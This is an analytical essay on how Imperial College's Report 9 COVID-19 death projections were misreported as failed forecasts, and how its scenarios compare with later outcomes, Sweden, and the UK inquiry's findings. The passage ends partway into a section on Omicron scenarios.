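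SAGE also received a slightly different version of the paper under the same title, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. The projected deaths are the same, but in SAGE's version suppression requires closing schools and universities, at least at first, whereas in the summary of the public version the government "may" need to close them. Ministers who followed the advice to SAGE would therefore have had a stronger reason to close schools than the public could see in Report 9.

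The evidence that the report influenced policy in the United States is weaker. HuffPost wrote that it had "jolted" the British and American governments into action, but the White House issued its first national social distancing guidelines on 16 March, the same day Imperial published the report. The published version is therefore unlikely to have prompted the guidelines, though American officials may have seen the results earlier.

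## From March 2020: how Report 9 came to be called a failed prediction

Commentators began calling Report 9 a failed prediction on 26 March 2020, ten days after it came out and a few weeks before hospital admissions peaked. There was no final death toll yet, so they relied on an answer that Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, had given to a committee of MPs on 25 March.

### The hearing on 25 March

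Ferguson gave evidence by video two days into the British lockdown. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK science, research and technology capability and influence in global disease outbreaks* (2020) records his answers. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, confused the scenarios. When he observed that demand for intensive care would peak at 30 times capacity, Ferguson replied, "That would be unmitigated." With the best form of mitigation, demand would peak at about eight times capacity, or about three times with the extra beds that the NHS was planning. Clark then took the threefold figure to be what Ferguson expected under the lockdown. Ferguson corrected him again, saying he thought some areas would come very close to capacity under the lockdown, but the country as a whole would stay within it.

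Clark also asked whether Ferguson had a projection of deaths. Ferguson said he had no detailed one based on the latest data, but that his team's report of 16 March, nine days earlier, had put the likely upper limit at about 20,000 deaths "with effectively a lockdown and an intense social distancing strategy". He added that the number could be substantially lower.

Report 9 had projected from 5,600 deaths (with a low R0 and early action) to more than 40,000 (with a high R0 and late action) under its strictest combination of measures. Ferguson's figure of 20,000 was his judgement of where in that range Britain would probably fall.

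The only important estimate he revised that day was R0, which he raised to about 3. He told the MPs that this strengthened the case for strict measures.

### The retraction claim

David Adam reported the hearing for New Scientist the same day. The fact-checking website Truth or Fiction (2020) quotes the passage that others picked up. Adam wrote that extra NHS capacity and "ongoing restrictions to people's movements" made Ferguson reasonably confident that the health service could cope. In the next sentence, he wrote that deaths "are now unlikely to exceed 20,000". Adam presumably meant "now that the country is in lockdown", but "now" made an old estimate sound new, and anyone who copied only the sentence about deaths left out the restrictions the estimate depended on.

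HuffPost UK's *Coronavirus Pressure On NHS To Peak In Three Weeks, Top Scientist Says* stated more explicitly that Ferguson's prediction depended on people strictly following the lockdown rules.

On 26 March Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter, wrote on Twitter that Ferguson's evidence was "a remarkable turn" from the man whose team had "warned of 500,000 UK deaths". A Washington Examiner headline said that the scientist who had predicted 500,000 deaths "revises to 20K or fewer". The Washington Times (2020) called it a "startling turnaround". The headline of The Blaze's *Scientist behind 'gold standard' model that predicted 500K deaths in UK* said that Ferguson admitted "he was off". Fundstrat, an investment research firm, passed the story on to its clients in *Imperial College reduces their forecasts for UK deaths down by 96%* (2020), while arguing that share prices were close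 to their lowest point.

Most of these outlets were on the political right, but *Good news* (2020), a post on the liberal blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, also reported that Ferguson had massively revised his prediction. Its headline now ends with "after UK adopts intensive suppression efforts".

Some of the articles included the condition in the text. The Blaze wrote that 510,000 people could die "if shutdown measures weren't taken". But its headline put 500,000 next to 20,000 as if both were estimates for the same scenario, and many people who shared the story probably read only the headline.

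Berenson also explained why Ferguson had supposedly changed his mind. If the virus spreads more easily, he argued, many more people must already have had it, so it must be less dangerous. The first step is reasonable, because people die weeks after they are infected, so a faster epidemic has more infections for each death so far. But most of the additional people caught the virus too recently to have died, so their survival isn't evidence that it is mild. A higher R0 raises the projection for a country that does nothing, because with random mixing, 94 percent of people catch the virus at an R0 of 3, compared with 88 percent at 2.4.

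He also objected that Ferguson was crediting a lockdown only two days old, when lockdowns were supposed to take two weeks or more to work. This would be a good objection to a claim that deaths had already fallen, but Ferguson was talking about future deaths.

Berenson also dropped a qualification. Ferguson had told the MPs that the proportion of those dying who would have died that year anyway "might be as much as half to two thirds". Berenson said that more than half would have.

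### A change of condition read as a change of mind

Ferguson replied on Twitter the same day that his evidence referred to deaths "in the presence of the very intensive social distancing" and other measures then in force. "Without those controls", he still expected deaths on the scale of Report 9, up to about 500,000. He added that his estimates of how deadly the virus was had not changed, and that if anything it seemed slightly more transmissible than it had before.

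The Daily Wire, a conservative website, had claimed that Ferguson admitted he was wrong. It added his statement and a correction, and changed the headline to *Epidemiologist Behind Highly-Cited Coronavirus Model Drastically Downgrades Projection*. The new headline was little better, since Ferguson had not downgraded the projection for either scenario. Adam told Truth or Fiction that the original claims were "dangerous nonsense". He explained that estimated deaths were lower because Britain had changed its approach, and that the much higher estimates would still apply if it hadn't.

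Several writers who might have welcomed a retraction also rejected the claim. National Review (2020), a conservative magazine, summarised the story about the "lying alarmist" and answered, "Well, no." It cited Report 9's projections for a country that locks down whenever necessary, some of which were below 20,000 deaths. It also criticised the model for leaving out widespread testing and contact tracing, which it expected to be the next step. The libertarian magazine Reason (2020) published a similar correction. The Dispatch's *Did a British Scientist Retract His Prediction* answered "Hardly", but wrongly gave 26,000 deaths as Report 9's highest projection under the strictest measures.

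The fullest explanation came from the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), which opposed lockdowns. The Daily Economy's *More Sensational Reporting on COVID-19 Estimates* called the 20,000 "the same old estimate". The same writer had complained a week earlier about outlets that reported 510,000 deaths as a prediction, and now complained about outlets that reported a retreat from it. The article explained that the team needed a no-response case to calculate how many lives each response would save. If the model gives 510,000 deaths with no response and 90,000 with a set of measures, those measures are estimated to save 420,000 lives.

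The same reasoning applies to Fundstrat's "96%". The fall from 500,000 to 20,000 deaths is the model's estimate of a lockdown's effect. A critic would need two estimates for the same condition to show that Ferguson had revised his model by 96 percent.

The critics were right that the outlook had improved. Consider a reader who trusted Report 9 on 16 March and thought the government equally likely to choose mitigation, with about 260,000 deaths, or suppression, with about 20,000. On average she would have expected:

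0.5 × 260,000 + 0.5 × 20,000 = 140,000 deaths

Once the government had chosen suppression, she would have expected 20,000 deaths, 120,000 fewer than before, even though neither of the projections behind her forecast had changed.

In the same week, newspapers also reported a result from a University of Oxford model without its conditions. They wrote that, according to Sunetra Gupta and her colleagues, half the British population might already have been infected. Kris De Meyer, a neuroscientist who studies science communication, told The Washington Times that the study "did emphatically not conclude" this, even tentatively. Half was the figure in one of four scenarios, all consistent with the British and Italian data, and in another only 5 percent had been infected. Ferguson, speaking of the Oxford study, told the MPs that SAGE had ruled out "the sort of assumptions actually in that paper".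 A writer at The Daily Economy misheard this as "some scenarios actually in our paper" and so believed that Ferguson was discarding some of his own results.

### Why people remembered 500,000

The figure of 510,000 deaths was one of dozens of results in Report 9, and at first it was not always the most prominent. On 17 March, Mahase (2020) reported in *Covid-19*, an article in the medical journal The BMJ, that the government's existing plan would lead to 260,000 deaths.

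In the United States, the most dramatic scenario spread fastest. Jeremy Young, a history professor, summarised Report 9 in 21 tweets that people copied widely on Facebook. He began with the 2.2 million deaths projected "if the United States did absolutely nothing". He then added deaths from a lack of ventilators, for a total of about 4 million, and scaled that up to 90 million deaths worldwide. This was more than twice the 40 million that the Imperial team projected ten days later. Young made clear that the scenario assumed no action, warned that the last step was "really fuzzy", and went on to describe mitigation and suppression. But if readers remembered only one thing from the thread, it would probably be the millions of deaths.

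By April, writers with no obvious hostility to the modellers were also misstating or omitting the conditions attached to the projections. The World Economic Forum wrote that Imperial had predicted up to 260,000 deaths "if the government had taken no action", but that was the figure for mitigation, and the figure for no action was 510,000. Defense One's *The Problem With Coronavirus Models Is How We Talk About Them* (2020) referred to the model "that predicted that 500,000 Britons would die", without stating any condition.

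Ferguson resigned from his government advisory role on 5 May after breaking lockdown rules, and commentators looked again at his record. By then there was a substantial death toll to compare with the old projection. In *Failures of an Influential COVID-19 Model Used to Justify Lockdowns*, Dayaratna (2020), a statistician at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that Imperial had forecast that by October more than 500,000 people in Great Britain "would die". He argued that models used for policy should be public, state their assumptions clearly and show how the results depend on them, and concluded that the Imperial model met none of these criteria. He had a point about the code, which was not public when the government relied on it. But Report 9 did state the no-intervention assumption behind the 500,000 figure, which Dayaratna left out, and it gave results for several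 values of R0.

Another article published by AIER attacked Imperial's American projections but still noted that Report 9 itself had called its "do nothing" scenario "unlikely", and that this scenario had "grabbed all the headlines".

Critics later listed the 500,000 figure among Ferguson's supposed failures. In June, Spiked's *Why is anyone still listening to Neil Ferguson?* (2020) set his "wild predictions" for COVID-19 beside earlier ones for bird flu and swine flu. A similar list circulated on social media as an image, and in November The Ferret, a Scottish investigative outlet, rated it false. Its fact-checkers explained that the 500,000 was a projection of what would happen if the government did nothing, and traced the origins of the other entries.

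| Entry in the list | What The Ferret found | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 65,000 deaths | A government planning figure for a "reasonable worst case", based on Ferguson's modelling | 457 in the UK |
| Bird flu, 200 million deaths | Ferguson's comment to the Guardian in 2005, scaling up the 1918 influenza pandemic to a larger population | 455 worldwide |
| BSE ("mad cow disease") | A range of 50 to 50,000 future deaths from the human form | 178 since 1995 |
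| Foot and mouth disease, 150,000 deaths | No evidence that he predicted any such number of human deaths | None from the 2001 outbreak |

The actual number of BSE deaths falls well within the projected range of 50 to 50,000, although a range that wide would cover most outcomes. The accusation of exaggeration makes sense only if the lower figure is ignored. The critics have a better case on bird flu. Ferguson told the newspaper that "you could scale it up to around 200 million people probably", but he didn't mention in the quotation that this would require a pandemic strain as deadly as the one in 1918. He also accepted some criticism over swine flu, telling a parliamentary committee in 2011 that the published worst case had not communicated the likely risk clearly.

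RCP8.5 became "business as usual" over years, mostly through research papers and official assessments, whereas the claim that Ferguson had retracted his figure spread in a day. National Review, Ferguson and Adam had all corrected it by that evening, but people kept repeating that he had predicted 500,000 deaths. Someone could accept that he had retracted nothing and still believe that he had made that forecast and been wrong.

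### The 20,000 was a forecast, and it failed

Ferguson's figure of 20,000 deaths was also conditional, but the lockdown was already in force when he gave it and he was reasonably confident that it would work, so he was in effect telling the MPs what he expected to happen. When he returned to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 10 June, the official toll was over 40,000, and he expected the first wave to reach about 50,000. Clark asked him, "What went wrong?"

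Ferguson's main answer was that the epidemic was further advanced than anybody knew. In the first two weeks of March, travellers from Italy and Spain had probably brought in 1,500 to 2,000 infections. His team had estimated that border checks were missing two thirds of imported cases, but the true share was probably 90 percent. There were therefore about ten imported cases for every one the checks found, rather than three. If infections double every 3.3 days, that difference puts the epidemic nearly six days further along. The effect on the model was probably smaller, because the team had also adjusted it to match reported deaths.

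The team had also thought that infections were doubling every 4.3 days, but the true figure was about 3.3. In a week without restrictions, infections grow about threefold at the slower rate and more than fourfold at the faster one. Ferguson had some warning of this by the March hearing, where he raised R0 to about 3, above every value tested in Report 9. He still quoted a death toll based on the older values, though he warned the MPs that the 20,000 figure did not use the most current data.

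His other explanation was care homes, which accounted for about half of the deaths. The team had assumed that the government would shield the homes, as its policy required. Instead, infection rates there were probably four times as high as in the general population, partly because many staff worked in more than one home and carried the virus between them. Clark objected that Ferguson had known the policy when he made the forecast. Ferguson answered that the policy had "simply failed to be enacted until very recently".

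This explanation is less convincing as a defence. Ferguson told the MPs in March that the 20,000 depended on a lockdown, but not that it depended on protecting care homes. He and other members of SAGE had pointed out the danger to care homes by early March, so he could have mentioned it. Adding a condition after a forecast fails can excuse almost any mistake. Even without the care home deaths, half of the 50,000 remain, and 25,000 is still above his limit.

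Other modellers projected too many deaths rather than too few. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington projected 66,314 British deaths within four months, according to the World Economic Forum. That was about 16,000 above Ferguson's June estimate for the first wave, while his own forecast was 30,000 below it. However, IHME's figures may not have been forecasts either. Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that critics who accused IHME's American model of understating the epidemic had misread a conditional projection. He thinks this mistake kept the public from seeing how dire the projections were.

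The people who announced Ferguson's retraction had taken the 20,000 figure as proof that the 500,000 was wrong, but the 20,000 turned out to be too low by a factor of about two and a half. Spiked attacked the 500,000 after Ferguson had explained this miss to the MPs, yet never mentioned the 20,000, which would have been a much better example of a failed forecast.

### Experiments on trust in projections

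Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 people in total to test how Americans respond to criticism of COVID-19 models and to uncertainty about them. Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models*, dates the experiments to May and June 2020, while the argument about Imperial's model continued.

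Some participants read that "some Democratic Governors have questioned the accuracy" of the models, while others read the same about Republican governors. Criticism from Democrats reduced support for science, but criticism from Republicans had little negative effect and even increased support among Democratic participants. Kreps and Kriner then used real statements, and a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, played down forecasting reduced support for using the models by 13 percent. They suggest that people expect Republicans to criticise the models and so learn little when they do. If so, the retraction story may have damaged trust less coming from conservative commentators than it would have coming from a Democratic governor.

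Kreps and Kriner also varied how messages handled uncertainty. Messages that stressed the most alarming outcomes and ignored uncertainty raised support for using models to guide policy by 21 percent. Acknowledging uncertainty was less persuasive, and in some contexts reduced trust. But they found that reversals in projections could weaken the benefit of the alarming messages, or reduce trust in science. A modeller who leaves out the uncertainty may therefore gain support at first but lose it if the projection is later reversed. This suggests that a false report of a reversal could also do harm, if readers respond to it as they would to a real one.

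The experiments measured what people said in a survey soon after reading a short message. They don't show how long the effects lasted, or whether anyone took fewer precautions as a result. Kriner thought people might respond differently a few months later, after COVID-19 science had become more political.

A similar experiment tested the effect of a real change of position. In early April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of COVID-19 deaths, and reminded a randomly chosen group that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. People in this group were less likely to change their own estimates of the death toll in response, and they trusted the government less. The president's inconsistency had made the CDC's projection less persuasive.

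Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, ran an experiment with 10,519 people. Giving a current COVID-19 statistic as a range made the number seem at most slightly less trustworthy and had no effect on trust in its source. This is encouraging for modellers who worry that printing a range beside a figure like 510,000 would reduce trust in them, although people may react differently to uncertainty about the future.

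These experiments varied criticism, uncertainty and earlier statements, not the condition attached to a projection. To test the misreading of Report 9 directly, researchers could tell one group that a model projected "510,000 deaths" and another that it projected "510,000 deaths if nobody responds". They could then give both groups the actual toll and ask whether the modellers had been wrong. They could also ask again a month later, when some of the second group may have forgotten the condition.

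## 2020 to 2025: checking Report 9 against what happened

Nobody can compare the projection of 510,000 deaths with an outcome, because Britain did respond to the epidemic. Other parts of Report 9 are easier to test because some of its scenarios resembled what the government did, researchers outside Imperial have rerun the model, and Sweden went through the same epidemic with much lighter measures.

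### Deaths under suppression

Report 9's suppression scenarios run for two years, to March 2022. By then the United Kingdom had counted about 160,000 deaths within 28 days of a positive test, and nearly 190,000 death certificates mentioned COVID-19. Northern Ireland, which the scenarios leave out, accounts for only two or three percent of either total. The BBC's higher figure of just under 227,000 deaths runs to May 2023, 14 months after the scenarios end.

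| | Deaths over two years |
|---|---|
| Isolation of cases, household quarantine, distancing of everyone and school closures | 5,600–51,000 |
| The same measures without school closures | 44,000–120,000 |
| What happened | 160,000–190,000 |
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 410,000–550,000 |

English schools closed in the first and third lockdowns but stayed open in the second, so British policy fell between the first two rows. Deaths were higher than the projection in either. Report 9 was therefore too optimistic about the strategy Britain chose, although most of its critics accused it of exaggeration.

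Ferguson told the UK's Covid inquiry that Report 9's scenarios had underestimated deaths in the first wave because suppression started later than in any of them (*Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, 2023). By 22 March, the day before the lockdown, Britain had passed the report's highest trigger, 400 new intensive care patients in a week. Ferguson and colleagues had recommended acting before the weekly number exceeded 200.

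The modellers had little data for judging how far the epidemic had advanced. By 14 March Great Britain had reported only 20 deaths, and officials were mostly testing travellers. The data they sent to modellers on 6 March covered 116 of the 164 confirmed cases, and all but eight of those 116 people had travelled or had been in contact with a traveller.

The later waves had causes other than a late start. England entered its second lockdown on 5 November 2020, more than six weeks after SAGE had listed a short lockdown among measures to consider immediately. The more contagious Alpha variant then spread over the winter. But vaccination began in December 2020, much sooner than Report 9 had expected. Late action and new variants raised the death toll while vaccines lowered it, so the two-year total is a poor test of the model. Still, a minister who took 51,000 deaths as the upper limit for strict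 suppression would have been badly misled.

Checking the model's inputs is a better test, since researchers could later measure most of them. The table uses the first-wave estimates from Ferguson's statement.

| Input | Report 9 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4, with 2.0 to 2.6 also tested | 2.8 to 3 |
| Infection fatality ratio | 0.9% | About 1% |
| Share of infected people who need hospital treatment | 4.4% | About 3% |
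| Time in intensive care | 10 days | Substantially shorter |
| Children's chance of catching the virus | Same as adults' | Lower for under-14s |

The differences in the third and fourth rows explain why the suppression scenarios overestimated the peak number of patients in intensive care even though they underestimated deaths. The model also assumed that every severely ill patient would go to hospital, but more than 3,000 people died of COVID-19 at home in the first wave, and many more died in care homes. Ferguson suggests that hospitals' decisions about whom to treat may explain part of the shorter stays, which would mean that the lower demand for beds was not entirely a good sign.

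The fatality ratio, the main uncertainty in the figure of 510,000 deaths, turned out to be nearly right. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 percent gives about 567,000 deaths, and a higher R0 would add more. Correcting the inputs therefore raises the no-response projection, though it can't show whether any population would go through such an epidemic without reacting.

### Running the code again

Critics had doubted whether the Imperial model's code worked. The files that Ferguson and colleagues released to reproduce Report 9's tables later received a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which an independent reviewer tries to reproduce published results. Ferguson also says that much simpler models, including one built at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, gave very similar results for the UK. A programming error is therefore an unlikely explanation for the projected half a million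 deaths. The agreement between models is weaker evidence about the epidemic itself, because they shared many assumptions about the virus.

Ken Rice and three colleagues at the University of Edinburgh came closer to a proper re-run in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (The BMJ, October 2020). They used the released code and the data available in March to simulate about 70 million people in the UK. They found that the model would have forecast the later deaths well with a starting R0 of about 3.5. If that is right, most of the gap between projected and actual deaths in the first wave came from changed assumptions, and little came from model error.

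However, Rice and his colleagues arrived at 3.5 by comparing the model with the outcome. Ferguson's later estimate from hospital data was only 2.8 to 3. In a further statement, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days, which in the Imperial model corresponds to an R0 of roughly 2.4 to 2.6. The high value may have compensated for the late start, since a faster epidemic is further along by 23 March. The re-run therefore shows that the model can reproduce the first wave after a change to one important number, but it would be stronger evidence if that number had been estimated independently of the outcome.

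Rice and his colleagues at Edinburgh also found that, in their simulations, closing schools and isolating younger people reduced the peak in intensive care but increased total deaths because of later waves. School closures had the same effect under mitigation in Report 9. The team calculated that no mitigation strategy would keep deaths below 200,000 without an effective vaccination programme.

That conclusion depended on vaccines arriving too late to help, but they arrived within nine months, so a lockdown that only postponed infections could prevent deaths. Even so, a later paper, *Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, modelled 74 countries using data up to 2022, and its median estimate was that closing schools had raised British COVID-19 deaths by 7 percent. In most of the other countries, it estimated that closures had reduced the burden of the disease. Seven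 percent is a small effect for a model to detect, so it is probably safer to conclude that closures had little effect on the British total than that they increased it.

In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Nature Computational Science, 2021), Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and colleagues measured how much uncertainty in the model's inputs affected its projected deaths. The model has 940 parameters, many of which nobody knew precisely in March 2020. The researchers identified 19 that affected the results most and varied them together over plausible ranges. Three accounted for about two thirds of the variation in projected deaths: the time before an infected person becomes infectious, the delay before cases isolate, and how far distancing reduces contacts in the community.

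They found that the model magnified uncertainty in its inputs by up to 300 percent, so an input known to within 10 percent could leave the output uncertain by about 30 percent. They also found substantial bias when they compared the results with the data, and concluded that varying the parameters was not enough, because the structure of the model and the choice of scenario were uncertain too. This is less favourable than the Edinburgh result, but the two are compatible, since a model can fit well with one well-chosen set of inputs and badly across the whole range that seemed reasonable beforehand.

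Suppression scenarios are especially sensitive because they keep R close to 1, where a small change decides whether cases grow or shrink. In Report 9, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases projected deaths by about a third if there is no response. With all four suppression measures and the earliest start, the same change more than doubles them, from 5,600 to 12,000. The no-response projection that critics attacked was among the most stable in Report 9, and much more stable than the low death counts projected under suppression.

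### Sweden

Sweden never ordered a general lockdown in the spring of 2020, and critics of Report 9 soon used the country as a test. In April, Jasmine Gardner, Peter Kasson and colleagues published *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity*, which used an individual-based model of Sweden's 10 million residents and followed the approach Ferguson's team had described. The model projected 96,000 deaths (range 52,000 to 183,000) by about the end of June, by which time about 5,500 people had died. It also projected demand for intensive care at more than 40 times the pre-pandemic capacity.

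In June 2020 Ferguson told a House of Lords committee that the Swedish group had not used or adapted Imperial's model. The correction was fair, but Imperial's own country results, behind Report 12, projected about 90,000 Swedish deaths without any intervention. After two years, Sweden had recorded about 18,000.

Imperial's projection of 90,000 deaths in Sweden assumed no response, but Sweden did respond. *Analysis of the Lockdown Effects on the Economy, Environment, and COVID-19 Spread* classes Sweden as a "non-lockdown" country but notes that the government limited gatherings to 50 people. The government also moved teaching online for universities and pupils over about 16, banned visits to care homes, and advised people to work from home and the over-70s to avoid contact with others. Many Swedes followed the advice. The low death toll therefore doesn't show that 90,000 was too high for a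 Sweden where neither the government nor the public responded.

The projection of 96,000 deaths can't be excused in this way, because Gardner and her colleagues calculated it for the strategy that the Swedish government was following on 10 April. Actual deaths were less than a ninth of the lower end of the range. In a second paper, *Managing COVID-19 spread with voluntary public-health measures*, Kasson and Lynn Kamerlin, who had both worked on the first, compared several versions of their model with Swedish data for April. The versions in which a large part of the population isolated voluntarily came closest to the reported deaths. The first model included the government's measures but greatly underestimated how people would respond to them.

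This is the critics' best case. It shows that a model of this type can be far too pessimistic about a country with a mild response, but not that Report 9 was wrong about Britain with no response. At Sweden's two-year death rate, Britain would have had about 110,000 deaths, fewer than it had with three lockdowns. The comparison is rough, partly because Swedes live in smaller households. By July 2020 Sweden's death rate was also about five times Denmark's and more than ten times Norway's, so comparing Sweden with those neighbours supports the opposite conclusion about its policy. Ferguson told the Lords that Sweden had gone a long way towards the same effect without a full lockdown.

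### How much people would have changed anyway

If people always take precautions when a deadly virus is spreading, no country will ever meet Report 9's condition. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson measured this effect in the United States in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (2021). They used mobile phone records of visits to more than 2.25 million businesses to compare places in the same local labour market but on different sides of a state or county boundary, where only one side had a shutdown order. People on both sides faced much the same epidemic, so the difference in visits should be due mainly to the order.

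Consumer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Visits had begun to fall before the orders, fell further where more people had died, and shifted from crowded shops to quieter ones. When states lifted their orders, visits recovered only modestly. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* lists several American studies with similar results, including one by Rojas and colleagues in which unemployment insurance claims did not differ significantly between states that had closed their schools and those that had not.

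Suppose a politician announces that lockdown saved the difference between 510,000 and the actual number of deaths. Part of that difference belongs to people who would have stayed at home without an order:

510,000 − actual = (510,000 − voluntary only) + (voluntary only − actual)

Here "voluntary only" means deaths in a country where the government imposes no restrictions but people take precautions anyway. Only the second bracket is the effect of lockdown. If the middle figure is, say, 200,000, the politician has credited lockdown with 310,000 lives that it did not save, even if the model is perfect.

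Imperial encouraged this kind of claim in June 2020 with an announcement headed *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths*. The study compared actual deaths in 11 countries with a model in which the virus kept spreading at its initial rate. It assumed that official measures, rather than gradual changes in behaviour, had caused the slowdown, so its estimate of the deaths prevented by the measures includes any deaths prevented by those changes in behaviour.

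Goolsbee and Syverson's result does not mean that lockdowns saved few lives, however. They measured visits to businesses, not infections, and they counted a shopper who stayed home on official advice as acting voluntarily. The last few percentage points of a reduction can also matter much more than the first. Suppose for simplicity that transmission falls in proportion to visits and R0 is 2.4. A voluntary fall of 53 points leaves R at 2.4 × 0.47 ≈ 1.13, so the epidemic keeps growing. Seven more points bring R down to 2.4 × 0.40 = 0.96, and it shrinks. After ten rounds of infection, new cases would have more than tripled without those seven points and fallen by a third with them.

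Researchers have also found it hard to separate the effects of fear and government measures in models. In *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the model's setting for fear of infection implies a 14 percent fall in demand in customer-facing industries at the peak. The researchers warn against reading this as the effect of fear, because the setting also reflects some of the effect of government measures. They had no data from a place without such measures.

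Ferguson gave the inquiry a similar reason for leaving spontaneous behaviour change out of Report 9, saying that nobody had a validated quantitative model of it. He defended the no-response scenario as standard practice and "the only way to quantify the potential benefits of acting". Following standard practice was reasonable for a report written in a few days, but "the only way" is too strong. A scenario with voluntary precautions, though harder to calculate, would also have provided a comparison, and a more useful one for judging a lockdown.

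Steven Riley, who co-wrote Report 9, had tried to include voluntary behaviour. In a paper that government modellers discussed on 11 March and SAGE considered on 16 March, he argued that once hospitals were overwhelmed, frightened people would partly suppress the epidemic. He projected that it would then last for up to 18 months and kill between 400,000 and 1.7 million people. The total is so high because he assumed that the fatality ratio would rise four- or fivefold when hospitals were full. Including voluntary behaviour does not necessarily lower a projection, because people may react only after many have died, and relax again when deaths fall.

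Ferguson thought at the time that history did not support such a long epidemic, and that the assumptions about overwhelmed hospitals were hard to defend in detail. He told the inquiry that both effects had arguably appeared during the pandemic, though on a smaller scale than Riley had assumed. His main example was Bulgaria, which locked down early in the spring of 2020 and had largely lifted its measures by the autumn. Excess deaths in November and December came to 0.25 percent of the population, more than the UK lost in two years. The Alpha variant killed another 0.2 percent between March and May 2021.

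Together these two waves killed 0.45 percent of Bulgarians, equivalent to about 290,000 people in Great Britain, and more waves followed. Report 9's 510,000 deaths are 0.78 percent of the population. Bulgaria came much closer than Sweden to the no-response condition but did not fully meet it, because its government closed schools, restaurants and shopping centres again in late November 2020. The Bulgarian figures make hundreds of thousands of British deaths plausible under a weak response, but they do not confirm 510,000.

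### The inquiry's verdict on timing

The public inquiry chaired by Baroness Hallett published its report on political decision-making in November 2025. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the response of all four UK governments was "too little, too late". The inquiry rejected the criticism that they had been wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March 2020, since without it the growth in transmission would have caused an unacceptable loss of life. But it found that they should have acted a week earlier, and that earlier restrictions might have made a mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. The last finding allows that voluntary precautions could have slowed transmission, because the restrictions the UK government introduced on 16 March were advisory.

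The inquiry also criticised the scientific advice. According to the BBC, it found that containment had failed by 12 March, but experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. It said that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, was wrong to wait for the World Health Organization to recognise a pandemic. Ferguson's evidence complicates this account, because on 27 February he had told other government modellers that he was more than 95 percent certain the virus was already spreading in the UK. Yet he did not strongly advise suppression before 13 March, partly because he thought scientists should not determine policy and partly because he doubted that the country could sustain such costly measures until a vaccine arrived.

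The inquiry's best-known number is itself a projection. The inquiry said modelling "shows" that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths up to 1 July 2020 if the government had imposed the lockdown on or immediately after 16 March. Tanner (2025) reports in *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* that this would have been a reduction of 48 percent. The 23,000 figure came from Ferguson's team, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

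As a rough calculation, if locking down a week earlier leaves 52 percent of the deaths, the delay multiplied them by 1/0.52, or about 1.9. An epidemic that doubles every four days would have grown more than threefold in that week. The model therefore seems to include a considerable slowdown between 16 and 23 March, when people were already following the new advice or taking their own precautions.

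Some critics think the slowdown went further. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, estimated infection dates from daily deaths and concluded that fatal infections were probably already falling before 23 March. His result depends on the assumed time from infection to death, but if he is right, the mandatory order mattered less than the inquiry believed. Stricter measures on 16 March could still have saved lives if infections were rising then. UnHerd (2025) complained more broadly that the inquiry had refused to consider peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce mortality.

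Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford academics, objected that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They have a point about the wording, because the inquiry's announcement gives neither a range for the 23,000 nor the assumptions behind it. Readers cannot tell how much the number would change if, for example, more people had already been staying at home by 16 March. But a claim that an earlier lockdown would have saved hardly anyone has the same weakness, because it also depends on a model of what would have happened if lockdown had started a week earlier.

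## 2021 to 2023: scenarios for later COVID-19 waves and a way to score them

In December 2021, modellers projected that the Omicron variant would cause between 600 and 6,000 deaths a day in England at its peak if the government imposed no further restrictions. The government imposed none, and deaths peaked at about 285 a day. Modellers can't attribute the difference to a lockdown, as they can with Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths, because there was no lockdown.

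### The scenarios of December 2021

Omicron reached the UK in late November 2021. By mid-December infections in England were doubling about every two days, faster than in March 2020, according to the minutes of the *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 16 December 2021* (2021). On 8 December the government had announced "Plan B" for England, which meant working from home where possible, masks in most indoor public places, and proof of vaccination or a negative test at large venues.

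Two groups did most of the modelling. Barnard, Davies and colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) wrote *Projected epidemiological consequences of the Omicron SARS-CoV-2 variant in England*, which varied how far Omicron escaped existing immunity and how well boosters worked. They had too little data on severity, so they assumed Omicron was intrinsically as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing. A group at the University of Warwick also tried lower severities. Both groups reported to SPI-M-O, the government's modelling committee, which Graham Medley chaired.

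Many people misunderstood the assumption about severity. Intrinsic severity compares two people of the same age and immunity who are infected with different variants, while realised severity compares everyone who catches one variant with everyone who catches the other. Omicron infected many people who already had some protection, so in LSHTM's model a young adult with Omicron was about half as likely to need hospital treatment as one with Delta. SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021) explains that the reduction was smaller for older people.

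On 15 December SPI-M-O gave ranges for an epidemic under Plan B alone. Nelson's *How Britain (narrowly) avoided lockdown last Christmas* reports that the cabinet decided against a lockdown five days later. When Medley gave evidence in March 2022, Aaron Bell, an MP on the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, compared the ranges with the outcome.

| Daily peak | Projected under Plan B | What happened |
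|---|---|---|
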